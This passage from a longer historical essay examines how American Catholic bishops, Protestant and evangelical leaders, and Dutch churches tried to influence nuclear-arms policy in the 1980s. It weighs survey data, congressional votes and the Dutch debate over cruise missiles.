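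Wald's re-examination gives better reasons for thinking that the bishops had something to do with it. He found that Catholic opinion on other kinds of government spending was essentially stable, so Catholics had not simply become more liberal about everything. He also found that Catholics with strong ties to their church were the most receptive to the message. This reversed the pattern in nearly all the earlier studies he reviewed, which had found devout Catholics to be more hawkish than lapsed ones. Catholics, the country's largest denomination, had also supplied only one percent of its conscientious objectors in the two world wars. There is no obvious reason why a general reaction against Reagan's military budget would be concentrated among the most committed Catholics.

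### Disputes over the size of the effect

Wald admitted that the survey question was far from ideal. It asked about military spending, while the bishops had written mainly about nuclear weapons. He defended Greeley's use of it, arguing that the wording covers nuclear weapons and that the bishops had called for cuts in both nuclear and conventional arsenals. But the bishops had also conceded that giving up the first use of nuclear weapons might require stronger conventional forces. A Catholic who accepted that argument could reasonably have told an interviewer that the country was spending too little on the military.

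NORC also interviewed a new sample of people each year, so the 1983 and 1984 results compare two different groups of Catholics rather than track changes in individual opinion. This is normal for surveys of this kind and works well enough when the groups are large.

Greeley's 1984 group was small because NORC was experimenting with the wording of the question. A third of the sample heard the old question, a third heard one about "national defense", and the rest heard one about "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only the people who had heard the old version, which would be roughly 125 Catholics, judging by the makeup of the sample in Davis and Sheatsley's report. With so few people, sampling error alone is about 10 points in either direction, so a measured rise of 20 points could reflect a true rise of anything from 10 to 30.

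Henry Kenski and William Lockwood thought the wording explained the result. In a 1988 essay, they compared Catholics with Protestants, allowing for other differences between them, and found a significant gap only among people who were asked the old question. They concluded that the two new versions were more accurate and that religious groups hardly differed on defense spending.

Wald replied that the old question was better because it was more precise. That's a fair point, since only the old version contains the word "armaments", which is the closest any of the three comes to the subject of the letter. He also found that the public as a whole had answered the old question and the "national defense" version identically, so he combined those two groups and dropped the third. His percentages differed only slightly from Greeley's, which would be surprising if the rise had occurred only among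 people who heard the old wording. Catholic opinion probably did shift, then, but the size of the shift is far less certain than Greeley's figure suggests.

The shift did not last. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5 points more likely than Protestants to say that the country spent too much on defense. Wald notes that the gap had been about that size before the letter.

Comparing Catholics with Protestants also can't show whether the gap between Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans widened or narrowed. The result for strongly attached Catholics doesn't show this either, because both parties had many of them in 1984.

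### Whether the bishops' name helped

A survey study by Joseph Tamney and Stephen Johnson (1985) and an experiment by Bruce McKeown and James Carlson (1987) examined whether people responded differently when they knew the message came from the bishops. Wald cites both for the finding that knowing the source seems neither to have helped nor to have hurt acceptance of what the letter said.

This may be good news for the bishops, whose critics had spent two years calling them partisan and out of their depth. If the public had largely accepted that charge, the bishops' name should have lost them support. But the average effect could also be zero because opposite reactions cancelled out, as they did with the pope's name in the Italian experiment on basic income.

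If the bishops' name did not make the letter more persuasive, the most likely explanation for the response of the most committed Catholics is that they heard more about it. They read diocesan newspapers and belonged to parish groups, so they encountered the letter's arguments more often than other Catholics did, and those arguments may have persuaded them regardless of who made them. Zaller found the same pattern with party cues, which affect attentive people most.

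Many Catholics had also agreed with the bishops before the letter, at least about the freeze. Jim Castelli, a journalist who wrote a book on the letter, said in U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988) that between 70 and 84 percent of Catholics supported a freeze in Gallup polls from 1982 to 1984, more than in any other religious group. A University of Notre Dame study found 92 percent in favor in 1983, at the height of the letter's publicity, and Castelli credited the letter with the difference. The inference is weak because the Notre Dame researchers were studying parish life and probably reached more active Catholics than Gallup did. Castelli was more convincing when he said that Catholics accepted the letter because it expressed what they already thought. Few Catholics were left to persuade about the freeze, but most had not yet turned against military spending.

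### What Catholics heard in church

In 1987, four years after the letter, less than a third of Catholics said they were familiar with it. Wald was not surprised, and pointed to a poll in which six times as many Americans could name the judge on the television show *The People's Court* as could name the chief justice. By that standard, that is a respectable audience for a long document on deterrence. But most of the people the bishops had the best chance of persuading did not know about the letter or did not remember it.

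Parishes did little to spread the letter's message. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 percent of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit. A 1989 national survey asked churchgoers whether their local pastor had spoken out on each of six political issues. Only 28 percent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, the lowest figure for any of the six, while more than 70 percent had heard about abortion, homelessness and sexual behavior. Protestants were about as likely as Catholics to have heard their pastor on disarmament, though no Protestant body had an equally famous document. The letter was six years old by then, so the survey is better evidence of how quickly priests dropped the subject than of what they preached in 1983.

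Before the bishops finished the letter, Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, told Ostling that its long-term effect would be minimal if it ended up in a file cabinet. The bishops printed and distributed it widely, but one of their own officials wrote in 1986 that the conference had acted merely as a clearing-house for information and had provided no programs or guidelines to encourage discussion. Priests who wanted to preach on the letter had to work out how on their own. Many may have decided that abortion was a safer subject, because the Church's teaching on it was plain, while the bishops had said that Catholics could disagree with much of what they wrote about weapons.

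Poor awareness of the letter doesn't prove that it failed. Wald allows that its ideas could have become common opinion by 1987, so that Catholics held them without knowing their source. However, the 1985 Gallup poll is evidence against this. If the bishops' ideas had spread this way, they had either spread equally among Protestants or stopped affecting Catholics' views on defense spending.

### The House vote on the freeze

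The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops adopted their letter. The events of the previous year make it hard to believe that the House had followed the bishops' advice, as John Cort wrote in *The Bishops Stay the Course*, an article in the left-wing magazine Dissent.

A nuclear freeze had support from both parties well before the bishops finished their letter. In November 1980, the month they commissioned it, a freeze referendum in western Massachusetts won in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a history of the freeze campaign and the White House's response to it. In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* that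 seven of the 26 were Republicans. That August, opponents replaced the freeze text on the House floor by 204 votes to 202, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

The bishops' drafts may have helped the nuclear freeze campaign before the final letter was published. Voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures in November 1982, days after the second draft came out. Dissent's *The Bishops and the Bomb* asked how much the draft had influenced those results and answered, "Nobody knows". The measures had been heading for the ballot long before the draft appeared, so it can hardly have been decisive.

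By April 1983, supporters of the freeze resolution were confident of winning in the House. The Democratic speaker, Thomas O'Neill, predicted a margin of 50 to 100 votes, according to Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). The margin was 129. Late changes to the resolution are a simpler explanation for the extra votes than the bishops' influence. Opponents, most of them Republicans, had delayed a vote for nearly two months. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that they gave way soon after winning an amendment, by 221 votes to 203, that would end a freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reports that both sides claimed victory after more than 40 hours of debate. Reagan still opposed the resolution, but in a statement the next day, now in the Reagan Library, he called it "greatly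 improved".

The final resolution was much weaker than the bishops' recommendations. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the United States could keep modernizing and deploying weapons until both countries ratified an agreement, and could then replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. The resolution also provided for a research program to assure American "nuclear deterrent superiority", although the bishops had told governments not to seek superiority. It was not binding, since it only urged the president to negotiate.

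Meanwhile, the parties had become more divided. On 21 April the House voted 214 to 194 to cut short the debate. Every vote in favor came from a Democrat, while 34 Democrats and 160 Republicans voted against it. O'Neill insisted that the freeze was "not a Democratic issue" and that members should vote their consciences. Opponents of the freeze replied that the Democrats were turning the resolution into a vote of no confidence in Reagan's arms policy.

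The vote on 4 May was less partisan than that. Democrats held fewer than 270 seats, so at least nine Republicans must have voted for the resolution. If the 34 Democrats who had resisted in April also voted against it in May, more than 40 Republicans voted for it. Some of them had probably backed a freeze since 1982, and others may have changed their minds once the amendment made a yes vote easier to defend. Bishops may have persuaded a few, but the vote totals can't show whether they did.

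Illinois is a small test case, because Bernardin was archbishop of Chicago and the bishops had just met there. Illinois Issues (1983) reported that the state's representatives split along party lines on the freeze, with one clear exception, William Lipinski, a Chicago Democrat who voted against it. Some Catholics in Congress had also opposed the bishops openly. In a letter to Bernardin that Crisis Magazine published, a group of them listed difficulties with the bishops' draft and reminded him that laymen were responsible for "the concrete application of moral principles". They welcomed his spiritual guidance but considered defense policy their own job.

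### The MX missile

A vote on funding a weapon is a harder test of the letter's influence than a nonbinding resolution. The MX, one of the two weapons named in the bishops' note, was a new land-based missile with ten warheads. In December 1982 the House voted to cut $988 million for building it but kept money for research. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* described this as the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon. It linked the vote to the November elections, which had shown members how dovish the public had become.

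After the letter, the House changed direction and on 24 May 1983 backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a panel appointed by Reagan that wanted to deploy the MX missile alongside new efforts at arms control. In a statement held by the Reagan Library, Reagan thanked members of both parties for a "wise, courageous step forward". On 20 July an amendment to remove the MX from the defense budget failed by 207 votes to 220, according to Voteview. Republicans had fewer than 170 seats, so more than 50 Democrats must have voted to keep the missile. The amendment would have passed if seven of them had switched sides.

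If the House's approval of the freeze on 4 May is evidence of the bishops' influence, its approval of the MX missile three weeks later is evidence against it, though nobody would argue that the bishops caused the reversal. By voting for both, a moderate Democrat could tell his constituents that he wanted to end the arms race without having to cancel a weapon. The politicians who crossed party lines on the MX moved toward Reagan's position and away from the one the bishops preferred.

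The freeze went no further after the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 on 31 October 1983 to set aside Edward Kennedy's freeze amendment. Voteview attributes the motion to Robert Dole, a Republican.

### Catholic voters in 1984

Reagan's advisers had expected him to lose Catholic votes because of the letter. He had won Catholics in 1980 by only 47 percent to 46, by Maar's figures, and Republicans lost seven percent of the Catholic vote in the 1982 midterm elections. In an anonymous memo that circulated in the administration that December, the writer accused the bishops of dragging out their debate to keep their opposition to Reagan on the front pages. The writer warned of deeper losses in 1984 and proposed a remedy, written in capital letters as "THE ABORTION ISSUE". The bishops also opposed abortion, but the writer thought they disagreed about which issue should come first, and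 that Reagan could use his own record on abortion to win Catholics back.

In August 1982, before the letter was published, Reagan spoke to a Catholic audience in Hartford, Connecticut. His remarks against abortion drew wide applause, but his moral defense of the nuclear deterrent drew only mild applause.

The losses did not occur. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 and a majority of Catholic voters, although white Catholics still leaned Democratic in party identification. Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, supported a nuclear freeze and his party's platform called for one, so anyone who wanted to vote on the issue had a clear choice.

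Maar gives two reasons why the freeze did not decide the election. Politicians had adopted its popular language while compromising on its content, as the House did in May 1983. Reagan had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build defenses against missiles, that March, which let him present himself as the man to end the nuclear threat. Neither reason has much to do with the bishops. Eugene Kennedy, a psychologist and former priest, gave a simpler reason two years before the election, telling Ostling that nobody could "deliver a Catholic vote on anything any more".

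The change of opinion Greeley measured could still have been real despite the election result. A voter could tell an interviewer in February 1984 that the country spent too much on arms, and still vote for Reagan in November because her husband was back at work.

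## American Protestants in the nuclear freeze debate

While the Catholic bishops worked on their letter, Protestant leaders were giving Americans conflicting advice. The mainline denominations (the older, generally more liberal ones, such as the Methodists, Presbyterians and Episcopalians) mostly opposed the arms race. Evangelicals were divided. Ronald Reagan asked them in person to reject the nuclear freeze, and the television preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against it, but Billy Graham, the country's best-known evangelist, wanted all nuclear weapons destroyed.

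### The mainline churches and *In Defense of Creation*

The National Council of Churches, a federation dominated by mainline denominations, took an early position on the freeze, and the Episcopal Church criticized American nuclear policy in 1982. Sojourners, a magazine of the evangelical left, wrote in its editorial *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* (1986) that virtually every American denomination had by then condemned the arms race. It criticized the mainstream churches for still not questioning deterrence itself.

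In April 1986, about 100 bishops on the United Methodist Council of Bishops voted unanimously for *In Defense of Creation*, a short pastoral letter with a long study document attached. The bishops had spent two years preparing the letter and study, taking testimony from theologians and from military and scientific experts. Their church had about 10 million members.

The Catholic bishops had accepted deterrence on the condition that it was a step toward disarmament. Because the arsenals had grown, the Methodist bishops concluded that it was not, and that the churches could no longer bless it even as a temporary measure. They also said "a clear and unconditioned No" to any use of nuclear weapons, a question the Catholics had left open. They reasoned that any nuclear war would violate the rule against attacking civilians, and that no government could wage one intending to do more good than harm,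 according to *Methodist Bishops' Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics*, a Los Angeles Times report on the first draft.

The Methodist position was clearer than the Catholic one, but it raised a new difficulty. If even temporary deterrence is wrong, a government should apparently scrap its weapons at once, and the Methodists did not ask for that. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodists Seek Freeze on A-Arms* (1986), the drafters admitted the conflict but pointed out that they had called for unilateral and even risky initiatives as well as reciprocal ones. Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian, published a critique, *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*, in 1988.

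The Methodists also took more positions that a Republican could dismiss as partisan. They expressed a "complete lack of confidence" in Reagan's planned missile defenses. The draft condemned the MX, Trident and Pershing II missiles, along with several Soviet weapons, and criticized the government for buying arms with money taken from food stamps and school lunches. The parties were already fighting over cuts to those programs. Twelve of the roughly 75 Methodists in Congress objected to the draft, saying that the bishops had not adequately considered the Soviet threat.

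Methodist churchgoers were probably more likely to hear their bishops' letter than Catholics were to hear theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops' Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday* reported that ministers at nearly all of the 400 Methodist churches in Southern California and Hawaii planned to read it aloud on the same Sunday. Few Catholics seem to have learned of their bishops' 1983 letter from the pulpit. But in Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary of the United Methodist Bishops' "In Defense of Creation"*, a speaker who visited a Methodist congregation in Des Moines 25 years later recalls that some older members remembered the document but knew of no significant follow-up. The Methodist letter had also come too late to help the freeze, which the Senate had set aside in 1983.

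### Billy Graham changes his mind

In 1954 Graham wrote that either Communism or Christianity must die. Time's *At a conference, Billy Graham glosses over Soviet persecution* observed that by 1979 he seemed to regard nuclear war as the greater evil. In Michaelson and Wallis's Sojourners interview *A Change of Heart*, he attributed the change to talking with pessimistic leaders in many countries, visiting churches in Eastern Europe and going back to what the Bible says about peacemakers. He admitted that he had sometimes "confused the kingdom of God with the American way of life". The United States and the Soviet Union had just negotiated SALT II, and Graham said he wished they were already working on "SALT X", meaning the total destruction of nuclear arms. He also said he was not a pacifist and did not favor unilateral disarmament.

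Other evangelicals were moving the same way. Early in 1979, at least 400 Southern Baptists met in Louisville, endorsed SALT II and asked local churches to preach peace. Christianity Today's *Peace Causes* (1979) reports that both President Jimmy Carter and W. A. Criswell, pastor of the First Baptist Church of Dallas, gave the meeting their blessing. Criswell, a prominent conservative, could support an arms-control meeting without seeming to switch sides.

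In May 1982 Graham went to Moscow to address a conference on nuclear war hosted by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. According to the text in *Graham's Mission to Moscow*, he asked for a moratorium on hostile rhetoric, a summit where leaders could get to know each other, and "mutual, balanced, verifiable" arms reductions. He also urged governments to respect the rights of religious believers. He declined to offer a detailed disarmament plan because he did not think he was competent to do so, and because people might take specific remarks as political.

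The trip still brought Graham severe criticism at home. CCEL's *Thawing the Cold War* quotes the conservative columnist William F. Buckley, "Billy, won't you please come home?", and a San Diego newspaper that accused Graham of letting the Soviets exploit his good name. In Christianity Today's *William Franklin Graham* (1988), he recalled agonizing over the invitation and consulting Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon, who told him it was a big risk.

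Arthur Gay, who became president of the National Association of Evangelicals that year, credited Graham with starting the rethinking among evangelicals, saying people began to listen once Graham had the courage to "take flak". They listened partly because Graham had kept his distance from Washington since the mid-1970s. He believed even the appearance of partisanship weakened a preacher's credibility, according to Christianity Today's *Concerns of the Evangelist*. But his caution limited what he could achieve. Reagan said he, too, wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons one day, so a Republican could agree with Graham about the goal and still oppose the freeze.

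### Reagan's appeal to the National Association of Evangelicals

The National Association of Evangelicals, which had about 3.5 million members, came closest to speaking for evangelicals as a whole. It worked by consensus, and its member churches included pacifist Mennonites and Brethren. A resolution it passed in 1982, quoted in Christianity Today's *NAE's Social Awareness Grows*, expressed deep concern about a nuclear holocaust and urged national leaders to seek a meaningful arms control agreement, but did not endorse a freeze.

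That autumn Richard Cizik, a researcher in the Association's Washington office, said many administration officials were counting on conservative evangelicals to counterbalance the liberal churches. He said in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Jump with Both Feet into Debate on Nuclear Arms* (1982) that both sides were courting evangelicals.

On 3 December 1982 Robert Dugan, who ran the Washington office of the National Association of Evangelicals, invited Reagan to the Association's convention in Orlando and suggested that he talk about national defense. In letters now in the Reagan Library's *Evangelicals* folder, Dugan told Reagan's aides that the National Council of Churches had placed itself on the left and that the Catholic bishops were drifting the same way. Evangelicals, he wrote, were still undecided and were "potentially, a major bloc of support". He added that his office was working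 "behind the scenes" against the drift toward the freeze, partly by influencing evangelical journals, although the Association presented itself publicly as neutral. Five months before the Catholic bishops finished their letter, Dugan was already sorting churches by their politics and offering the president evangelical support against those on the left.

Reagan spoke in Orlando on 8 March 1983. In a February memo, two of his aides recommended school prayer, abortion and infanticide as subjects and did not mention nuclear weapons. Most of the speech was about subjects like these, and Reagan turned to the Soviet Union only in what he called his final point. The speech is now famous for the phrase "an evil empire", which he used there.

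Reagan's *"Evil Empire" Speech* (1983) also contains a practical case against the freeze. He argued that it would reward the Soviets for their military buildup, leave them no reason to negotiate seriously over the deep cuts he had proposed in Geneva, and prevent the United States from replacing aging weapons. He said an honest freeze would need long negotiations over what to limit and how to check compliance, and that the version its supporters wanted would be nearly impossible to verify.

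He then asked the delegates to speak out against people who would leave the country in "a position of military and moral inferiority". He also warned them against "the temptation of pride", by which he meant declaring themselves above the dispute and blaming both sides equally. That came close to telling his hosts to give up their neutrality.

The Association stayed neutral on the freeze, at least officially. The audience interrupted Reagan with applause about 18 times, but Gay, on stage, did not clap for the remarks on the freeze. He explained in Christianity Today's *Reagan Courts Evangelical Clout against Nuclear Freeze* that at least a quarter of the Association's members rejected either all war or nuclear war, and that he had no right to quash their view. White House aides insisted on having "Onward Christian Soldiers" as Reagan left, which annoyed organizers who feared looking militant.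 The next day the delegates heard two theologians argue opposite sides of the question. Thomas Zimmerman, who led the Assemblies of God, the largest member denomination, said nuclear weapons were not a priority. He said his church had not grown by taking up issues on which people could reasonably disagree.

Reagan could win some evangelical support against the freeze without a resolution from the National Association of Evangelicals. He had opposed the freeze in the same speech in which he discussed school prayer and abortion, and the New York Times reported the speech on its front page. Evangelicals who already trusted him on abortion now had a cue on arms control as well.

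### Falwell and the evangelical left

Falwell gave the same cue more bluntly and more often. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*, he preached against the freeze on 400 television stations, attacked it in a prime-time special, and said it would lead to "slavery for our children". He raised money by promising to fight the "freeze-niks" in Washington. His organizations mailed more than three and a half million letters to potential new supporters in the late summer of 1983 alone, according to Facing South's *The Appeal of the New Right* (1984), though not all of them were about nuclear weapons.

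Moral Majority, Jerry Falwell's political organization, was officially nonpartisan, but in May 1983 it urgently asked supporters to disrupt a Democratic fundraising telethon. Its message, which Christianity Today's *Moral Majority Disrupts the Democratic Party Telethon* reproduces, accused the Democrats of raising money for "liberal, anti-family, pro-homosexual, pro-nuclear freeze, pro-abortion candidates". Reagan's opponents also grouped the freeze with social issues. Before the 1984 election they ran a television advertisement, described by Time, in which Reagan and Falwell invited viewers to "their party". Guests had to oppose abortion, the Equal Rights Amendment and a verifiable freeze.

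The evangelicals who supported a freeze had a much smaller platform. Ronald Sider, a seminary professor, led Evangelicals for Social Action, and Jim Wallis edited Sojourners, whose community protested every year against an arms exhibition at a Washington hotel. Their supporters at the 1982 protest included Douglas Badger of the antiabortion Christian Action Council, who, like the Catholic bishops, did not fit easily into either party. Sider wanted the National Association of Evangelicals to spend several years studying nuclear weapons with the bishops' sophistication. He said that if current policy was wrong, the association's neutrality was a failure on the most important issue after salvation.

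Sider, Wallis and Dugan sat on the committee for a May 1983 conference in Pasadena, where 1,400 evangelicals discussed peacemaking. Dugan had promised the White House that he would try to get strong conservative voices heard there. But the theologians Harold O. J. Brown, Carl Henry and Francis Schaeffer declined to come. Brown said he feared the meeting would tilt to the left, and their absence made that more likely.

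Mark Hatfield, the Republican senator who introduced the freeze resolution with Edward Kennedy, was the clearest example of an evangelical who broke with his party. He had probably not needed persuading, since by 1979 he was already considering a vote against SALT II because it allowed new American weapons.

### What evangelicals told Gallup

Dugan's office knew of no data on what ordinary evangelicals thought, so it commissioned a poll. Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in mid-May 1983, two months after Reagan's speech and about two weeks after the Catholic bishops' vote. It counted people as evangelicals if they said they were born again, believed the Bible to be God's inspired Word and had urged others to believe in Christ. Evangelicals made up 17 percent of the sample, or about 260 people, so the results for them could be off by about six percentage points either way.

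Gallup asked whether people would favor a deal between the superpowers for "an immediate, verifiable freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports the results, comparing evangelicals sometimes with non-evangelicals and sometimes with the whole public.

| Question | Evangelicals | Comparison group |
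|---|---|---|
| Verifiable freeze by both countries | 60% favor, 18% oppose, 22% no opinion | 75% favor, 16% oppose, 9% no opinion (non-evangelicals) |
| Reagan's handling of nuclear arms | 41% approve, 26% disapprove, 33% no opinion | 43% approve, 34% disapprove, 23% no opinion (general public) |
| Freeze by the United States alone | 15% favor | 22% favor (general public) |
| Continued buildup on both sides raises the risk of war more than American inferiority does | 19% agree | 31% agree (non-evangelicals) |

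Six in ten evangelicals favored a nuclear freeze in the same month that Falwell's organization was using "pro-nuclear freeze" as an insult. Evangelicals were less supportive than other Americans mainly because more of them were undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, 77 percent of evangelicals and about 82 percent of other Americans were in favor.

Jim Bell, who analyzed the poll for the Association, thought this support was mostly hypothetical, because 76 percent of evangelicals doubted that the Soviets would allow inspections. A similar share of the general public had the same doubt, so his point applies to support for the freeze nationwide. His better evidence is that more than half of evangelicals thought American inferiority was the greater danger. A 1984 study in Christianity Today found the same mixture of views among evangelical voters, with support for both a freeze and higher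 defense spending.

Without an earlier poll, nobody can tell whether Reagan's speech changed evangelicals' minds. If he had rallied them, they would probably have approved of his nuclear policy more than other Americans did, but by May they did not. The published figures are not broken down by party. A quarter of the evangelicals in the sample were not white, and many of those were probably Democrats, so support for the freeze may have been lower among white Republican evangelicals.

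Dean Curry, a political scientist at the evangelical Messiah College, used the poll to argue that evangelical leaders had moved left while ordinary evangelicals had not. In Crisis Magazine's *Evangelicals and Peace*, he pointed out that 85 percent of evangelicals believed a good Christian could support having nuclear weapons, and that 61 percent (excluding those without an opinion) approved of Reagan's policy. His argument fit Sider and Wallis, who rejected deterrence, but on the freeze ordinary evangelicals were closer to Sider than to Falwell or Dugan. Dugan took the mixed results as a reason for the Association not to take a position.

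### Arguments from sin, Scripture and the end of the world

Evangelicals on both sides began from the doctrine that human beings are sinful. Curry concluded that governments in a fallen world must sometimes keep the peace by force. He respected pacifists who reminded others of God's kingdom to come, but he thought it dangerous to run a foreign policy as if that kingdom had arrived. Graham argued from the same doctrine that deterrence would eventually fail, because wicked human hearts will sooner or later produce another Hitler, whom fear of retaliation will not stop. Curry's argument depends on Soviet leaders being dangerous but rational enough to deter, whereas Graham's depends on at least one future leader being neither careful nor sane. The longer the weapons exist, the harder it is to rule out such a leader.

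They also disagreed over whether America was better than its enemy. Graham told his Moscow audience that no nation was "exempt from blame" for the state of the world. Reagan and Curry thought such talk blinded Christians to the crimes of Communist governments. Curry added that freedom and the protection of the innocent matter more than biological survival. Reagan made a similar point in Orlando with a story about a young father who would rather see his daughters die believing in God than grow up under Communism without faith. The argument depends on nuclear war and Communist rule being the only choices, which supporters of a negotiated freeze denied.

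Sider and Brown debated deterrence more directly at the Orlando convention. Sider argued that threatening to use nuclear weapons is as immoral as using them, and that the scale of a nuclear war makes just-war reasoning useless. Brown replied that a credible threat prevents the weapons from being used at all. He respected people who opposed every war, but thought those who opposed only nuclear war were inconsistent and reacting to fear of the consequences. That objection is weak against anyone in the just-war tradition, which has always required governments to weigh consequences.

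Some evangelicals expected a nuclear war because they thought the Bible predicted one. Falwell told the Los Angeles Times that nuclear weapons would destroy the Russians at Armageddon, as Scheer reported in *The Prophet of 'Worldly Methods'*. He also taught that saved Christians would be spared the suffering. A person who believes this has less reason to work for disarmament, but might still do so. Graham also expected Christ to return and end war, but he called it an evasion to do nothing in the meantime. He said that he likewise kept preaching the gospel even though he knew not everyone would accept it.

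Curry collected the evangelical replies to the Catholic bishops in *Evangelicals and the Bishops' Pastoral Letter* (1984), which grew out of the Pasadena conference. Its contributors covered the same subjects as the bishops, from the Bible and just war to deterrence and the promotion of peace, and often contradicted one another. Archbishop John O'Connor, who had been the hawk on the bishops' drafting committee, wrote the foreword. Mark Vander Vennen, a Toronto writer, praised several essays in his review. Richard Mouw explained the Catholic history behind the letter, Theodore Malloch and James Skillen applied the just-war tests to nuclear weapons, and Robert De Vries surveyed past and possible arms treaties.

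Vander Vennen thought every contributor was at his weakest when appealing to Scripture, which he found embarrassing in a tradition founded on it. Some used the Bible glibly. Others relied on the principle that God asks different things of persons and of nations, but ignored the many passages addressed to nations. The book's political effect was also limited because it offered evangelicals a debate rather than a common position like the letter that nearly all the Catholic bishops had supported.

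### Later evangelical efforts

In 1984 the National Association of Evangelicals started a program to help churches study war and peace, with Curry as an adviser. Its polling had found that few evangelical churches provided a forum for the subject, according to Christianity Today's *A New Program Will Help Churches Study War and Peace*. The organizers promised not to advocate policies. But Christianity Today's *Weaving a Seamless Garment out of Peace, Freedom, and Security* reports that the guidelines the Association later issued accepted deterrence, so long as hatred was not the reason for it, and did not criticize any specific American policy. The Methodist and Presbyterian documents of the time questioned whether deterrence was moral.

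Evangelicals began campaigning on nuclear weapons again after Barack Obama took office. Tyler Wigg-Stevenson, a Baptist minister, launched the Two Futures Project in 2009 to persuade evangelicals to support abolition. In November 2011 the National Association of Evangelicals called for further verified reductions and ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty.

Thirteen Republican senators had already voted in December 2010 for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. Several former Republican secretaries of state and senior military officers had urged them to ratify it, and Obama had promised more money to modernize the arsenal. Those are more likely reasons for their votes than anything evangelical leaders said. A vote on the test ban treaty would have been a better measure of the Association's influence on Republicans, but the Senate did not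 hold one during Obama's presidency.

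## Dutch churches and the decision on cruise missiles

American churches had to persuade politicians in two large parties that did not depend on them, and no one can show that their statements led to the House vote for a nuclear freeze in May 1983. Dutch churchgoers had their own governing party, the center-right Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA), which led every cabinet during the long dispute over American cruise missiles. A council that the Dutch churches had founded led the campaign against the missiles. The government delayed its decision for almost six years before agreeing to take the missiles, but it never received them.

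### The Interchurch Peace Council

Nine denominations founded the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) in 1966, according to PAX's *Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (IKV)*. Mergers have since reduced its members to seven, including the Catholic Church, the main Protestant church and the Quakers. Hogebrink (1999), in *The 'Gnadenfrist Approach' as a Contribution to Raising the Moral Nuclear Threshold*, links the founding to John XXIII's encyclical *Pacem in Terris* and to a wish to keep peace on the agenda when churches were turning their attention to colonialism and racism. He sat on the IKV's board himself.

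Jim and Nancy Forest's *Hollanditis* (2019) recounts that for ten years the IKV mainly prepared a Peace Week, which churches held each September. Local branches took up the themes and often kept working on them afterwards. The Wilson Center's *The Inter-Church Peace Council and the Nuclear Arms Race*, which draws on the council's archive, describes a 1974 meeting at which some members complained that Peace Week meant little more than organizing an evening and collecting money. Others objected that the national council overruled the branches.

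Years of negotiation had not reduced the arsenals, so since 1972 the IKV had been considering a different approach, in which one country would take a small step of its own and expect the other side to answer with another. In March 1977 the chairman, Ben ter Veer, proposed the openly announced removal of all nuclear weapons from Dutch soil as such a step. He admitted that this carried risks but thought it would teach people "that the hellhounds do not immediately break loose". The slogan became "Help rid the world of nuclear weapons, beginning with the Netherlands".

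Ter Veer had lost patience with persuading officials and wanted to win over the public. That June, IKV (1977) asked supporters to raise the subject at home and in their parishes, and to work through party branches and trade unions. It hoped for a Netherlands without nuclear weapons in about ten years. The American bishops later left this kind of work largely to parish priests.

A dispute over the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, began almost at once. The Dutch communist party organized the main petition against it. IKV members did not object to the text, but in November 1977 they decided not to endorse it as an organization because they worried about the council's independence. They evidently saw the danger of being identified with a political party, which was easiest to avoid when the petition was a communist one.

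### What the churches taught

The Netherlands Reformed Church, the largest Protestant church in the country, had rejected nuclear weapons in 1962, two decades before the American Catholic bishops wrote their letter. Its synod called its position "a no without any yes" and said Christians could not take part in using the weapons even if their government demanded it. Because governments could not abolish the weapons overnight, the synod spoke of a *Gnadenfrist*, German for a period of grace. In the synod's view, God's patience had given humanity time to find another kind of security, and people had a duty to use that time.

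In 1979 the synod published a discussion report that asked whether they had. Governments were by then planning nuclear deterrence well into the 1990s, which made it hard to describe as temporary. According to Hogebrink, the report went through seven editions, congregations held thousands of meetings about it, and the synod received 700 letters. At the end of 1980 the synod issued a new four-page pastoral letter, which now rejected storing the weapons as plainly as using them and supported unilateral steps of the kind the IKV proposed.

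Catholic teaching still allowed deterrence on conditions. The Dutch bishops published a letter in 1983, one of eight by national bishops' conferences that year. *Geweldloosheid* (1984), an article comparing the eight letters in the Flemish journal *Streven*, suggests that the Dutch bishops wanted to avoid offending either side, and the CDA in particular. Hogebrink plays down the churches' difference over deterrence because both recommended roughly the same measures. But the difference mattered to a Catholic member of parliament, who could accept the missiles as a regrettable part of deterrence without contradicting his bishops on the principle.

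Other Christians defended deterrence outright or opposed unilateral disarmament. The 1962 letter had caused stormy debates among military chaplains. A rival group, the Interchurch Committee for Bilateral Disarmament, wanted both sides to reduce their weapons together. No Nukes' *A new moral debate about nuclear weapons in the churches* says some churches would not condemn deterrence because they were reluctant to join the political polarization of the 1980s and had a pastoral duty to members in the armed forces.

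Cardinal Jean-Marie Lustiger of Paris, quoted in Streven, made a harsher objection. He thought it presumptuous for a country to act as a prophet by disarming first. Belgium or the Netherlands might do it, he said, because they risked nothing and did not provide for their own defense anyway. This weakens the IKV's argument from example, since disarmament by a small country under American protection proves little about what happens when a nuclear power disarms. But the IKV was asking for a first step that a small country could take, and the low risk of that step was one of its attractions.

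### The missiles and the Christian Democrats

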